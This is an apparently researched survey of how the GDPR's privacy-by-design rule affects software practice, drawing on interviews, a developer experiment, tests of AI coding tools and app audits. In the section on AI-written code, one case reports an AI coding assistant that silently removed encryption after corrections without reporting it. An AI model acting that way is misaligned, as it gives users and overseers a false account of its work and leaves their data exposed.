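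In a decentralised design, each phone creates its own codes from a secret key. Every day it replaces the key by running it through a one-way function. A user who tests positive uploads the key from the first day she was likely to be infectious. Other phones download it, recreate her codes from that day onwards and look for matches in their own records. Nobody can reverse the function to recover her earlier codes, and the server receives no information about whom she met. Someone who had recorded Bluetooth signals around a city could still link her codes for the infectious days. A variant of the protocol prevents this but requires every phone to download more data.

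Academic specialists in security and cryptography provided most of the expertise. One of them, Troncoso, helped design the decentralised protocol DP-3T. Apple and Google controlled the platform. An app could not reliably use Bluetooth in the background without support from the phone's operating system, and the two companies built that support around a protocol very similar to DP-3T. More than 40 apps in Europe and the Americas came to use it, and they were downloaded at least 90 million times.

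The British health service first built a centralised app, partly because officials wanted data on how the virus was spreading, but the government abandoned it for Apple and Google's decentralised system in June 2020. Epidemiologists in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia, where authorities had accepted the decentralised design, wanted to add up a person's exposure over a whole day, which the first version of the companies' software did not allow. Their apps had to query the software repeatedly, and warnings arrived up to eight hours late until a later version fixed the problem. The apps also collected so little data that authorities could not quickly show the apps worked, although researchers in at least three countries later found evidence that they did.

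Article 25 is unlikely to explain the outcome. France ran a centralised app under the same GDPR, so the law evidently allowed both designs. The case fits the translation view, because experts had turned data minimisation into a detailed protocol at the right moment. It also fits the authority view's claim that someone needs power over the product, but two platform companies held that power, rather than a regulator or the health authorities that ran the apps.

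Even with a good protocol, the teams still had privacy problems to solve. An infected user's phone had to contact the server to upload its key, so anyone watching the network could infer from the connection that the user had tested positive. The standard remedy is for apps to also send fake uploads, but the developers had to guess what normal use would look like, and too many fakes would drain batteries.

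### Reused services and weekly releases

Contact-tracing apps and the toll prototype each had a single purpose. Their design teams could start from scratch and included specialists in cryptography. Kostova and her co-authors, writing about their own field, argue that most products have none of these advantages. Two of them, Gürses and Troncoso, had helped to create the toll example. The group reviewed twelve academic methods for engineering privacy by design. Eight assumed that one party controlled the whole system, and nine assumed that engineers completed the design before writing the code. The method of Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz made both assumptions.

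A company that built a toll service today would probably rent storage from one supplier and bill calculation from another. Even if both suppliers encrypted everything, they could count the requests and estimate how many customers the company had. The company's engineers could hide this number by mixing in fake requests. But if a supplier later moved to a cheaper cloud plan and its service slowed down, the engineers would have to either serve customers more slowly or send fewer fake requests, which would weaken the protection. The supplier's published interface would not have changed, so the engineers might not realise that the privacy analysis was out of date.

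The company's own changes cause similar trouble. Many software teams release a new version every week or two, and some release several times a day. If the sales department wants a new discount, a programmer with access to all the journeys can add it in an afternoon. In the cryptographic design, the same request may change what the car commits to and has to prove, and Kostova and colleagues warn that the team may need to redo the design from scratch.

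Privacy protection also gets in the way of routine maintenance. A developer looking for an error in a bill wants to see the journeys behind it, which the design deliberately hides, and fake requests make the service's real behaviour harder to follow. Teams often run several versions of a product at once to compare them, and each version can send data somewhere new.

Academic research offers these teams little help. Kostova and colleagues examined 118 privacy papers from three leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019, and only 13 considered that a system's environment might change. They hold researchers only partly responsible, because a company that wanted to use the stronger techniques would have to do without many standard tools, hire developers willing to work that way and find patient investors. They see some promise in purpose limitation, because programmers already like to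 build small services that do one thing. So far, though, companies have mostly put such limits in contracts rather than code.

Less ambitious requirements are easier to keep meeting through frequent releases. Most of the developers whom Pang and colleagues interviewed at the Dutch consultancy had a similar idea of data minimisation, and one explained it as having fewer mandatory fields. A tester can check the mandatory fields in a minute, and removing some requires no cryptography. But the customer has to agree to do without the data, and customers sometimes asked for details, such as dates of birth, that made the developers wonder whether the request complied with the GDPR.

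## What developers say reaches them

Few development teams include a cryptographer, so the effect of a by-design mandate usually depends on what ordinary developers take privacy to mean and on who tells them what to build. For *Privacy by designers*, Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2017) interviewed 27 developers about such questions between March 2013 and February 2014, when the GDPR was only a proposal. They chose people who designed software, mostly architects responsible for the high-level structure of large systems, because privacy by design is supposed to change design decisions. Their interviews provide a baseline for those that other researchers conducted after the GDPR took effect.

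### Privacy as security

Most of the 27 developers defined privacy as a form of security, which meant keeping hackers out and preventing leaks. About half mentioned using data only for the purpose it was collected for. Only one mentioned data minimisation, and nobody mentioned people's right to have wrong data corrected. A developer who thinks this way looks for threats outside the company and has little reason to worry about what the company itself does with the data.

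Their past work showed the same habit. When Hadar and colleagues asked 27 developers for a privacy solution they had designed or built, eleven had no example. Six described security measures, and seven described measures that protect users only if the system's operator behaves well. Three described fairly basic changes to the architecture, and none had rethought a system's whole structure for privacy, as the designers of the toll system did. All 27 used encryption. Many knew of other techniques but did not use them. One gave this reason for not setting data to expire: "Information is valuable to the company and therefore is not deleted."

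Seventeen of the 27 developers said that privacy was not their responsibility, and only six clearly accepted it. Hadar and colleagues concluded that developers mostly followed the "organizational privacy climate", their shared sense of what the company rewards and expects. Ten described a climate that favoured privacy. The other seventeen felt that the company expected them to overlook it, often against its own written policy. One sometimes wondered whether a purpose for collecting data was legal, but added, "once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization". Another, who had seen two companies, said that at one of them people led on privacy, so developers had to deal with it. The developers described both the climate and their own behaviour in the same interviews, so we cannot tell from them whether one caused the other. Still, the climate explanation fits the authority view better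 than a simple lack of knowledge does.

The confusion of privacy with security continued after the GDPR took effect. In late 2022, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product owners and project managers, for *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*. Five of the developers brought up security techniques when asked about privacy. Four of those five also said that security alone was not enough, so they may have mentioned it because it was familiar rather than because they thought it was all that privacy required. Eight of the ten coordinators also counted encryption and authentication as privacy measures, which matters because coordinators usually pass the requirements on.

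### How a requirement travels

Nineteen of the twenty developers and experts said they often had no direct contact with the other group. In the most common arrangement, a company hired an outside expert to write the privacy requirements, a coordinator forwarded them, and the expert was no longer available when the developers had questions. In other companies, the two sides exchanged comments on the requirements document. Some held meetings where developers could question the expert directly.

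Horstmann and colleagues also asked the interviewees how they would handle sample requirements, including two that a privacy expert might consider specific. The first was to add access control to a database table. Seven of the ten developers said they would need a clearer definition, and six coordinators could not tell what the developers were supposed to build, because the requirement did not specify who should see which parts of the table. The second was to set a maximum time for keeping data. Most developers could describe a script to delete old records, but a coordinator pointed out that a deleted form survives in the backup and returns when the company restores it.

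The experts rarely learned what happened next. Eight of the ten relied on other employees to tell them whether the developers had met the requirements, and five said they lacked the technical skill to check. Four said an audit might look at the matter again. Another said of the usual procedure, "It's normally just sent out and then that's it". One developer had never seen anyone formally assess a finished system against the privacy requirements, even at larger organisations. A company in this position can sincerely record that its software complies when it does not. The paperwork view attributes this gap between records and software to companies preferring symbolic compliance to real change, but it can also arise because nobody who understands the requirement can read the code.

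### More caution, but no less data

Developers who worked under the GDPR in its first six years reported more new procedure than change in practice. Zhang, Ebbers and Martin (2024) interviewed nine people at seven companies between December 2023 and mid-2024 for *Implementing GDPR*, a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They found that companies had become more cautious but were not collecting less data. Collection had become technically easier, and companies wanted more data to improve their services. Developers spent more time on documentation, reviews and approvals, and two colleagues said their teams had moved a fifth of their staff to GDPR compliance. Many companies changed only what they had to, when a business partner required it or they risked a penalty. One project leader said, "Punishment provides motivation".

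*FIfF-Kommunikation*, a German journal on computing and society, published the study in 2024, and the issue's editors summarised it as showing no substantial change, somewhat more care and, above all, more bureaucracy. That is close to what the paperwork view predicts. But the finding about data volumes is based on nine people's impressions, and nobody measured how much the companies collected. The total is also a poor test of whether the law mattered, because a company may collect more data than in 2018 and still much less than it would have without the GDPR. The project leader's team anonymised data to comply, and he would have preferred to collect more if the rules had been looser. The law changed what his team did, in the sense that the team would otherwise have decided differently.

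Two software architects at a home appliance company said, by contrast, that the GDPR had hardly changed their practice because German law already required data minimisation. A researcher who saw only their current product might wrongly credit the GDPR for its design.

### Tools refused and releases held

Saha, Stäcker and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence of influence in *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy*, based on interviews with 15 developers in five European countries. They asked how developers keep a company's privacy policy, which tells users what happens to their data, consistent with what the software does. A mismatch can be fixed by changing either the policy or the code.

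Much of the work the developers described was of the first kind. Before adding an outside service, such as a payment or analytics tool, they listed the data it would receive and sent the list to the lawyers. A senior developer at a large German property company kept this information in a spreadsheet, which the legal team used to write a new passage for the policy. A front-end developer deleted passages about tools the team no longer used and told the lawyers afterwards. One team wrote a glossary with its compliance staff to explain terms such as "encryption at rest". A developer of healthcare software said that his team treated undocumented software as unfinished and could not release it.

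This work makes the policy more accurate, which users and regulators need. But it doesn't by itself reduce what the company collects, because the company can fix an inconsistency by adding a paragraph about its new tracker to the policy, and the product changes only if someone who reads the list can refuse the tracker.

Some lawyers did refuse. The developer at the property company said his team had sometimes found no problem with a tool, but the lawyers objected that its terms allowed the supplier to process the data elsewhere or pass them to third parties. The lawyers told the developers, "We strongly advise against using this tool", and the developers looked for alternatives. A software architect at a large British media company needed legal approval for any additional information his team wanted to collect about its audience. Other developers built a new tool into the product but held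 the release until the lawyers approved it.

These effects on technical decisions are real, but they are harder to trace to Article 25. A lawyer who worries about where a supplier sends data may be thinking of the GDPR's separate rules on processors or on transfers abroad. Not every instruction from the lawyers was clearly about privacy, either. The same developer at the property company had to remove material about certain projects from the website at short notice, without learning why. He guessed that someone had threatened legal action.

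The most thorough change to a system came from a customer's demands. An architect of human resources software in Britain described an unusually strict client who wanted nobody to be able to access data in a form that could identify certain people. He traced the data through the databases, the reports and every small service in the system, and then had to prove to the client through tests that he had met the requirement. Article 25 puts pressure on software suppliers mainly through their customers, and in this case that pressure worked. But he also said that clients generally found privacy boring and resisted requirements that would limit what the software could do, because compliance "doesn't make them money".

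### How the work comes undone

Saha and colleagues identify symbolic compliance as an important reason why policy and software diverge. The developers described companies that cared more about whether a policy looked flawless from outside than whether it was true. The architect at the media company said the lawyers' main motivation was "protecting the business, not protecting the user".

A lack of resources had a similar effect. Developers mentioned short deadlines, legal teams without technical staff and a lack of money for security tools. An engineer at a British start-up with no privacy specialist half expected that one would "rip everything up" and tell the team it had done everything wrong. Even developers who knew that the code didn't match the policy often lacked the time or authority to fix the mismatch.

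At the property company, the lawyers had the power to stop a tool, but their review came late. Management asked for a feature, middle managers passed the request down, and the developers were told to "just do it". The developers then had to go back up the hierarchy for the approvals. If the lawyers had ruled out the tool at the start, nobody would have spent time on it. One developer raised the matter himself, and he thought the change would probably have gone online if he hadn't. The legal team therefore depended on him to notice the problem and report it, although nobody had clearly given him that job.

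Other companies kept developers out of privacy questions altogether. Product owners dealt with the lawyers and gave developers finished requirements. This saved the developers time but excluded the people most likely to notice that the data were going somewhere new. One developer said that privacy received attention during the first build and less during later changes. When a product has a new release every week or two, most of its changes come after the first build.

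Developers also loosened controls themselves. The healthcare developer's team agreed with its compliance staff to relax some documentation requirements and to stop testing the whole app before releasing a small fix. That may have been sensible, because slow approval can leave users exposed to a known security flaw. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had made a sensible change or had lost interest in its own rules.

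The label of symbolic compliance calls for some caution. The researchers set out to learn which organisational influences lead to "symbolic rather than substantive alignment", so they were already looking for it, and they did not interview the lawyers whose motives the developers described. Horstmann and colleagues did interview privacy experts. Eight of the ten named fear of fines as a main reason for getting the requirements right, which lends the developers' complaint some support. But six said that developers saw them as a disruption ("You're always seen as the blocker", said one), and some had met developers who refused to carry out a requirement because it made no sense to them. A legal team that a developer describes as indifferent could see that developer as uncooperative.

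### Designers and privacy champions

*We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (Yao, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with 12 user interface designers who know and care about privacy. If ignorance or indifference were the whole problem, designers like these should usually get their way. They lay out the forms and screens that collect data, so they can often see when a question is unnecessary. One consultant, whose rule was "If we don't need to ask, don't ask," had told a client to stop asking for birthdays and questioned why people had to fill in a form before a free trial.

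Designers often lost arguments over privacy. At a German online shop, a dispute over the cookie banner went up to management, which told the team to do only the minimum. The designer there said of privacy proposals in general that "if it's turned down, it's turned down". Freelancers had no say once they had delivered the design, and junior designers drew what others had specified. Several designers pointed out that they controlled only the screen, while developers decided what happened to the data behind it. Developers sometimes rejected a design because an outside service the product relied on needed the data.

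Law helped some designers, but mostly as a threat. A designer in India worked on recruitment emails that had no unsubscribe link, and the team leader knew but did nothing. The designer began to push back after learning that people in some countries could sue over the missing link. In the Netherlands, a designer worked with a business analyst and a legal team that carried out privacy impact assessments several years before the GDPR took effect. They went somewhat beyond the rules because they thought it was right. Willing colleagues with some standing in the company made the difference there.

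The designer at the German shop also compared the GDPR with the rules on making websites accessible to disabled people. Examples of good and bad accessible design were easy to find, but the designer had not come across good examples for the GDPR. In other disputes the team used a website that shows the best and worst practices in online shops, because precise examples made it easier to convince managers. This supports the translation view in an unexpected way, because designers with little power can use concrete guidance to win arguments as well as to learn what to build.

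Some teams rely on a privacy champion, a member who cares about privacy and whom colleagues consult even if giving such advice is not part of the job. Nine of the 30 people in Horstmann and colleagues' study mentioned someone like this. One coordinator said the whole team took its questions to an engineer who had worked at a large American data company. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (Prybylo, Haghighi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main study of champions, for which Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea interviewed 12 people in 2021. Champions faced a poor privacy culture, conflicts with business aims and a lack of standard tools, and worked mainly through informal conversations and the support of managers. Saha and colleagues found developers doing much the same without being called champions, and warn that such informal habits cover a company's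 products unevenly. A company that depends on one enthusiast may also lose much of its privacy expertise when that person changes jobs.

### Who agreed to talk

The way researchers found their interviewees affects how much weight these accounts can bear.

| Study | Participants | Countries | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar and colleagues | 27 developers who design software | Not given; the researchers worked in Israel | LinkedIn and professional acquaintances |
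| Horstmann and colleagues | 10 developers, 10 coordinators, 10 privacy experts | 16, including India, the US, the UK and Kenya | Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 people with backgrounds in programming or data protection | At least two described working under German law | LinkedIn, email and personal referrals |
| Saha and colleagues | 15 developers | Germany (7), the UK (5), Italy, Poland and Portugal (1 each) | 11 through Prolific, which pays research participants, and 4 through the researchers' contacts |
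| Yao and colleagues | 12 interface designers who advocate privacy | Seven, with three participants in the EU | Five had published articles on privacy; seven came through LinkedIn and personal contacts |

People who agree to talk about privacy probably think about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 31 developers whom Horstmann and colleagues invited, 15 declined, compared with 2 of 12 privacy experts. Saha and colleagues required participants to know that their software needed a privacy policy, and Yao and colleagues deliberately looked for advocates. Hadar and colleagues expected developers to give privacy even less attention at work, where they have deadlines and nobody asks about it, than they did in the interviews. This suggests the studies overstate how much privacy reaches the average developer. But the studies could also overstate how often privacy is overruled, because people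 who care about it notice when it is overruled and may remember those cases better than routine approvals.

The comparison over time is weaker still. None of the researchers returned to the same people or companies after the GDPR, and each group asked different questions. Approvals and legal reviews are more prominent in the later interviews, but ten of Hadar and colleagues' 27 developers already described company privacy procedures in 2013 and 2014. According to Zhang and colleagues, Iwaya and others interviewed 30 engineers in non-European countries and found only four who actively used privacy by design in their organisations. The GDPR may explain part of the difference from European firms, but so may the choice of people and questions.

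Records of code changes depend less on memory than developers' own accounts do. In *Understanding the Impact of Data Privacy Regulations on Software and Its Stakeholders*, Franke compared proposed changes to open-source projects on GitHub, some of which were explicitly related to the GDPR. Those proposals show that the regulation created coding work for at least some programmers, although a change that mentions the GDPR may add only a consent banner.

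### Knowledge, time or authority

Developers clearly lack knowledge about privacy. Many confuse it with security, and in the programming study *Sorry for bugging you so much* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025), most professionals wrote code that did not comply with the GDPR. But the designers and the developer at the property company knew enough to spot a problem and still could not be sure of fixing it. Researchers often selected people for their awareness, so the interviews can show that knowledge is not enough, but not how much a team loses without it.

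Developers often lack time for privacy because they lack the authority to change the schedule. A designer who wants more time to consider privacy needs a manager to delay the launch, and one designer said managers mostly worried about the timeline and might reject such a request. Another said that when the people in charge look for corners to cut, "privacy might be the first thing that goes". The company that moved a fifth of its staff to GDPR work found the time because someone who controlled the budget decided to make that move.

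Authority seems to matter most, since the clearest changes to products involved someone who could refuse, such as a lawyer rejecting a tool or a client demanding proof. But people can use authority only on what they can see. A lawyer can read an analytics tool's terms and reject it, but can't tell from the code whether old records are deleted from the backups or how many employees can search a table. Unless someone with technical knowledge checks, developers make those choices, and most of the developers who spoke to Hadar and colleagues said privacy was somebody else's job.

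## Does instruction or expert help produce compliant code?

Interviews with developers don't show what they would have built if nobody had mentioned privacy. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Sorry for bugging you so much*. They paid 30 software developers in Germany €315 each to spend up to five hours extending a health app. Patients used the app to book appointments, and doctors could use it to ask patients for access to their health records.

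The researchers randomly assigned 30 developers to three groups of ten. The control group read task descriptions that did not mention privacy. The prompted group's task descriptions began and ended with a reminder to make sure their solutions complied with privacy regulations. The expert group got the same reminder and could question a certified data protection officer through a chat window.

### Working code and compliant code

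All participants first repaired the app's backup function, a task that raised no privacy issue but made sure they knew backups existed. Each of the three remaining tasks had an easy solution that worked but violated the GDPR.

One task was to process a patient's request for deletion. Removing the patient from the live database was enough to make the solution work, and 25 of the 30 developers did so. To comply, they also had to delete or anonymise the copies in the backups, and only three did this completely. One developer deleted every backup, which put everyone else's data at risk of loss. Real organisations struggle with backups too. An EDPB report published in February 2026 on how controllers in Europe handle the right to erasure included deleting data in backups among its seven main challenges, according to MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU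 data watchdogs* (2026).

Another task was to finish a search function that let doctors look up past treatments for a disease. A plain search of the database worked, but it let any doctor read about every patient. To comply, developers had to limit the results to the doctor's own patients or to patients who had granted access. Two developers hid patients' identities but still searched everyone's records, and the researchers gave them partial credit.

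The last task was to add a function for emailing advertisements to all users. The function counted as working if an email went out, but as compliant only if the code also checked that the recipient had agreed to receive advertising. The app had no way to record this consent, so the developer had to build one.

| Task | Control group | Prompted group | Expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a patient's data | 0 full, 2 partial | 1 full, 1 partial | 2 full |
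| Search past treatments | 1 full | 2 full, 2 partial | 3 full, 1 partial |
| Email advertisements | 0 | 0 | 2 full |
| Total, out of 30 | 1 full, 2 partial | 3 full, 3 partial | 7 full, 1 partial |

Horstmann and colleagues report that 79 of the 90 solutions were not compliant, but also that the three groups made 3, 6 and 8 compliant attempts, a total of 17, which would leave 73 failures. The figures differ because the researchers counted six partly compliant solutions both as compliant attempts and as failures.

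The 79 also include tasks that developers never finished. Developers produced 58 working solutions across the three tasks, and at most nine of those complied fully. None of the 13 working email functions asked for consent. The two developers who got credit for compliance on that task had written part of a consent check but had not finished the email function.

Six of the eleven fully compliant solutions were for the search task, probably because the app already had a permission system for health records, which five of the six developers reused. Cleaning the backups or recording consent took more work because the developers had no existing component to reuse. Once a system has a privacy control, the next programmer can comply with little extra effort.

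### Few developers asked the expert

Only four of the ten developers in the expert group contacted the expert, mostly to confirm what they already planned to do. One asked whether the deletion had to cover the backups and later called the answer "kind of obvious". Another, who used the chat the most and apologised to the expert for it, suggested emailing the advertisement to all existing users with a link to opt out of future ones, but was unsure about the idea.

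One developer who never asked for help was "kind of afraid of asking too much". Another just wanted to get the tasks done. A third claimed to have missed the chat, although the screen recording showed the developer reading the instructions and clicking on the chat window. Three people in the group said they had not needed help, but only one of them wrote a compliant solution.

Most of the group's better result came from the developers who asked the expert. Three of them wrote five of the group's seven fully compliant solutions. The six who never asked wrote two out of a possible 18, about the same rate as the prompted group. The expert's help may explain the difference, but the developers who chose to ask may also have been more careful to begin with.

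Ignorance explains only part of the failure. In interviews after the tasks, 28 of the 30 developers said that patient data should not simply be available to every doctor, and 22 brought up consent to the advertisements. Some of this was probably hindsight, since the interviewers asked about the privacy issues in each task, but some developers had noticed the problems while they worked. One in the prompted group stopped halfway through the email function when they realised what it would do. Another had doubts about emailing everyone and found no subscription system in the app, but went ahead anyway, explaining, "you want it, and then you get it". Ten developers mentioned existing code that they did not consider theirs to fix. Fourteen struggled with the technology, and four of them were so short of time that they prioritised getting the functions to work.

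### An earlier test with designs

Developers have similar trouble before they write any code. In *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, Senarath and Arachchilage (2018) asked 36 developers recruited through GitHub to design a service for consulting doctors online. They told the developers to treat privacy as a requirement, but also invited them to consider earning money by sharing data with insurers and hospitals. Each developer listed the data the service would collect, diagrammed the information flow and the database, and then answered questions about the work.

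Sixteen of the 36 did not consider anonymisation. Fourteen left out encryption, and half set no limit on how long to store data. Only eleven used pseudonymisation, the one measure named in Article 25.

These counts do not show that the designs were unlawful. A doctor who treats patients online may well need to know who they are, so leaving out anonymisation can be reasonable for part of the system. Senarath and Arachchilage also had no control group, so they could not measure the effect of the request for privacy.

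Their questionnaire is more informative. Twelve developers had trouble relating privacy principles to anything they could implement, and one said, "I should know to which extent". Fourteen could not tell whether they had succeeded. One developer claimed to have followed privacy by design but had not encrypted users' contact details or anonymised users in the database. The developers in the laboratory were also poor judges of their own work. Twelve had no confidence at all that they had complied, and the only one who was extremely confident had written no compliant solutions. The translation view would predict these results when a requirement doesn't specify what counts as passing.

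### How much 30 developers can prove

The differences between the three laboratory groups are suggestive at best. Each developer contributed up to three solutions, so counting people is safer than counting solutions. One person in the control group wrote at least one fully compliant solution, compared with three in the prompted group and five in the expert group. If the instructions and the expert had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the control and expert groups about one time in seven. The groups also differed in experience. Four of the ten people in the control group were students, trainees or apprentices, compared with one in the prompted group. The expert who answered questions in the chat also reviewed the compliance ratings.

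The low level of compliance is better established. The prompted and expert groups had 60 chances to write a fully compliant solution and did so ten times, even though the researchers had just told them to comply and they knew they were in a study.

The developers worked alone on unfamiliar code, without the colleagues, code review or legal sign-off they might have in a company. A reviewer might well have caught the unfiltered search, since nearly everyone saw the problem when asked about it. The backups would have been harder to catch, since only ten developers mentioned them even in the interviews. The study therefore measures the code a developer would submit for review, which may be worse than what a careful company would release. Many developers and privacy experts have described companies where nobody checks the code against the privacy requirements, and in those companies the released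 code may be much the same as what the developer submitted.

Six developers said that in real life they would take privacy questions to an expert or a legal team. But at least two of them were in the expert group and had not used the chat.

The experiment doesn't test the authority view, because the expert could advise but not hold back a release. It also tests only part of the translation view. No group received concrete requirements such as "delete the user from every backup", so the study cannot show how many failures a clearer specification would have prevented.

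### Code written by AI

Concrete requirements made a large difference in a test of AI coding tools. For *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, Liao, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 prompts that described only what an Android app should do, such as show the weather at the user's location. Three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the coding tool Cursor each generated all the apps. The researchers then checked the apps for practices that conflict with data minimisation, such as asking for the user's location before any feature needs it.

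They found between 46 and 59 risky practices for each tool. Nearly half arose because the apps let the phone back up their data without excluding anything sensitive. None of the tools mishandled fingerprints or face scans. Android provides a standard component that keeps this data away from the app.

When the researchers added their own coding guidelines to the prompts, the count fell to zero for all four tools. One guideline was to define specific backup rules instead of relying on the default. But the researchers wrote both the guidelines and the checks, so the result shows that the tools can follow specific instructions, not that the apps comply with the GDPR. They did not test a general reminder about privacy, which might have removed some of the problems by itself. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may avoid more of these practices without guidelines.

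Specific instructions worked less well in a longer project. For *Bad Vibes*, the campaign group Privacy International had an experienced developer build several programs with AI coding assistants. The first version of a messaging app sent messages without encryption. When the developer asked for encryption, the assistant wrote its own scheme instead of using the standard one. After further corrections, it began removing the encryption without reporting it, and the app still seemed to work. A simpler health app worked well, but it lacked a standard protection for stored passwords and gave administrators access to aggregated user data by default.

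These are case studies, so they don't show how common such faults are. An experienced developer could find the faults by reading the code, but many users of these tools can't. Automated checks might help. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) provides more than 1,900 annotated GDPR violations in source code for testing such checks.

Developers can also fail to pass a requirement on to an AI tool. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a study in which 44 professional developers worked on security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but only a few explicitly considered it when working with Copilot. None produced a fully secure solution, with or without the assistant. This result closely resembles that of the privacy experiment, and it is relevant to privacy because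 developers increasingly use AI assistants to write code meant to meet data protection requirements, as Madampe, Grundy and Arachchilage note in *AI-based Programming Assistants for Privacy-related Code Generation* (2025).

Developers can also ask an AI model what the law requires, without worrying about taking up an expert's time. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, gave 30 developers the description of a fitness app with ten privacy problems. The developers listed problems and remedies for ten minutes from their own knowledge, ten minutes with a web search and ten minutes with ChatGPT. They added an average of 5.2 items from their own knowledge, 1.8 from the web and 9.9 with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT average was much higher than the median of 4.5, largely because some developers pasted whole answers into their documents,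 including one who added 74 items.

Most of the developers found ChatGPT very or extremely useful. Its advice was usually sound but general, such as obtaining consent, collecting less data and auditing regularly. It often pointed out that the app had no limit on how long it kept data. But only six responses mentioned sharing users' locations, and six mentioned reusing their data to improve the app. ChatGPT rarely identified problems specific to the app unless the developer had already asked about them.

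## What audits find in software that has shipped

Outsiders can test a finished app or website without consulting its developers. They refuse tracking, record what the product sends and compare that with what the law or the company's privacy policy allows. Such tests show fairly well how many products comply today, but it is harder to measure how much the law changed what those products do.

### How apps respond to a refusal

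An Android phone has an advertising ID, a unique code that lets advertisers recognise the phone across apps and build a profile of its user. In the EU, an app needs the user's consent before it sends this code to advertisers. In *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID*, Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026) checked whether popular apps obeyed that rule. They studied apps that used the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), the advertising industry's standard way of asking for consent and storing the answer.

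In early 2025 the researchers downloaded 4,482 apps from the top charts of Google's app store onto a simulated phone with a European location. They opened and closed each app so that it would create its settings files, then searched those files for the framework's labels. Of the apps, 576 used the framework and displayed a consent banner. A program read the text on each banner's buttons and pressed the ones for accepting or refusing. The researchers then checked whether the app had recorded the choice correctly in its settings file.

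Reading the traffic took more preparation, because apps encrypt what they send. The researchers routed the phone's traffic through a program that could decrypt it, and made the phone trust that program's security certificate. Apps can block this interception by accepting only certain certificates, so the researchers disabled that check. A script searched each request for the advertising ID and other identifiers, such as the phone's location, and recorded where the app had sent them. The researchers counted a potential violation if the app sent the advertising ID before the user had made a choice or after the user had refused everything.

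| When the researchers recorded the traffic | Apps tested | Apps that sent the advertising ID |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user had made a choice | 513 | 55.3% |
| With a refusal of everything already stored | 550 | 66.2% |
| With an acceptance of everything already stored | 550 | 66.7% |

Refusing made almost no difference, since 364 apps sent the ID after a refusal and 367 after an acceptance. The gap was wider in the 20 seconds after the choice, at 28% after a refusal and 42% after an acceptance, but more than half of the apps had already sent the ID by then.

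The apps stored users' choices much better than they followed them. Only 15 of the 576 apps failed to save a refusal. In 2023, the industry body behind the framework had barred companies from basing personalised advertising on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. None of the 576 apps broke that rule. This fits the translation view, because the rule is precise about which values an app may store. The rest of the result fits the paperwork view, because the apps' records of users' choices were accurate but most of the apps then ignored those choices. The industry created the framework in 2018 to help companies comply with EU law, so the law did lead people to write code, but in most of these apps the code changed what users saw and hardly affected where their data went.

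Google made some of these decisions for the apps' developers. It supplied the banner in 90% of the apps, and its banners came with every legitimate-interest purpose already switched on for every advertising partner. Morel and colleagues argue that this may breach the duty of data protection by default. Google also suggests in its instructions that developers set the initial consent values to "true". Article 25 doesn't bind a company that only supplies software, though the researchers think Google's role might make it a joint controller with the developers.

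Developers could still use the framework and avoid the problem. In the test with stored choices, 131 developers had no app that sent the ID without consent, 238 had only apps that did, and 12 had some of each. Most developers apparently followed the same practice in all their apps.

These figures apply to popular apps that use one advertising framework, and developers outside the European Economic Area made 82% of those apps. Morel and colleagues summarise studies of broader samples, which found lower rates. Nguyen and others found potential violations in 28% of 86,000 Android apps in 2021 and 2022, and Koch and others found them in 43% of a smaller set of Android and iPhone apps a year later. The rates don't form a trend, because each group of researchers chose its apps differently and only the later groups pressed buttons on the banners. *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (2026)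 cites a worse figure, that only 9.9% of 1,201 apps obtained consent before collecting data.

### Privacy policies compared with traffic

Researchers can also compare an app's traffic with its privacy policy. Saha and colleagues report that nearly all such studies have found mismatches, often because developers added an outside component that collects data the policy doesn't mention.

*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest recent comparisons of the data apps send with the data their privacy policies declare. It covers 2,611 apps from the Spanish version of Google's store, each run on a real phone, left idle for two minutes and then given simulated random taps for three. A language model read the policies and listed the kinds of data that each one declared. Of the 2,187 apps with a usable policy, 1,248 sent personal data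 during the test, and 491 of those sent at least one kind that their policy left out.

Most of the omissions were technical details such as the phone's model and software version. These don't identify anyone by themselves, though they can help a company recognise the same phone again. Only 0.5% of the apps sent location data without declaring it. A count of mismatches therefore mixes minor omissions with serious ones.

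Apps from public bodies sent undeclared data much more often than commercial ones (49.5% against 15.1%). Almost all the public-sector apps had policies in Spanish, while most of the commercial apps had theirs in English. Apps with Spanish policies were about as likely to send personal data as apps with English ones (58% and 57%), but more likely to send undeclared data (38% and 13%). This suggests that the two groups differed more in how fully their policies described the apps than in whether the apps sent data. Because a company can fix a mismatch by editing its policy, a good score on this test is weak evidence of data minimisation.

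An app's privacy disclosures don't always match each other. Google's app store displays a short privacy label for each app, which the developer fills in. Moran and colleagues found that the label and the privacy policy disagreed in 71% of the 2,047 apps that had both, most often because the label left out something that was in the policy.

*Breaking the illusion* (2025) reports an automated check of 5,823 popular websites, which found consent violations in 96.8% of the 3,599 forms that relied on consent. The most common violation was giving users no way to withdraw consent. Developers have to build withdrawal as an extra function, like the consent record that most developers in the health app experiment left out.

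### Opt-out signals with and without a law behind them

The first attempts to have browsers refuse tracking on users' behalf depended on websites' goodwill. Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences, websites declared their privacy practices in a form browsers could read. Its successor, Do Not Track, had the browser send each site a request not to track the user. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the failure of both to a lack of enforcement.

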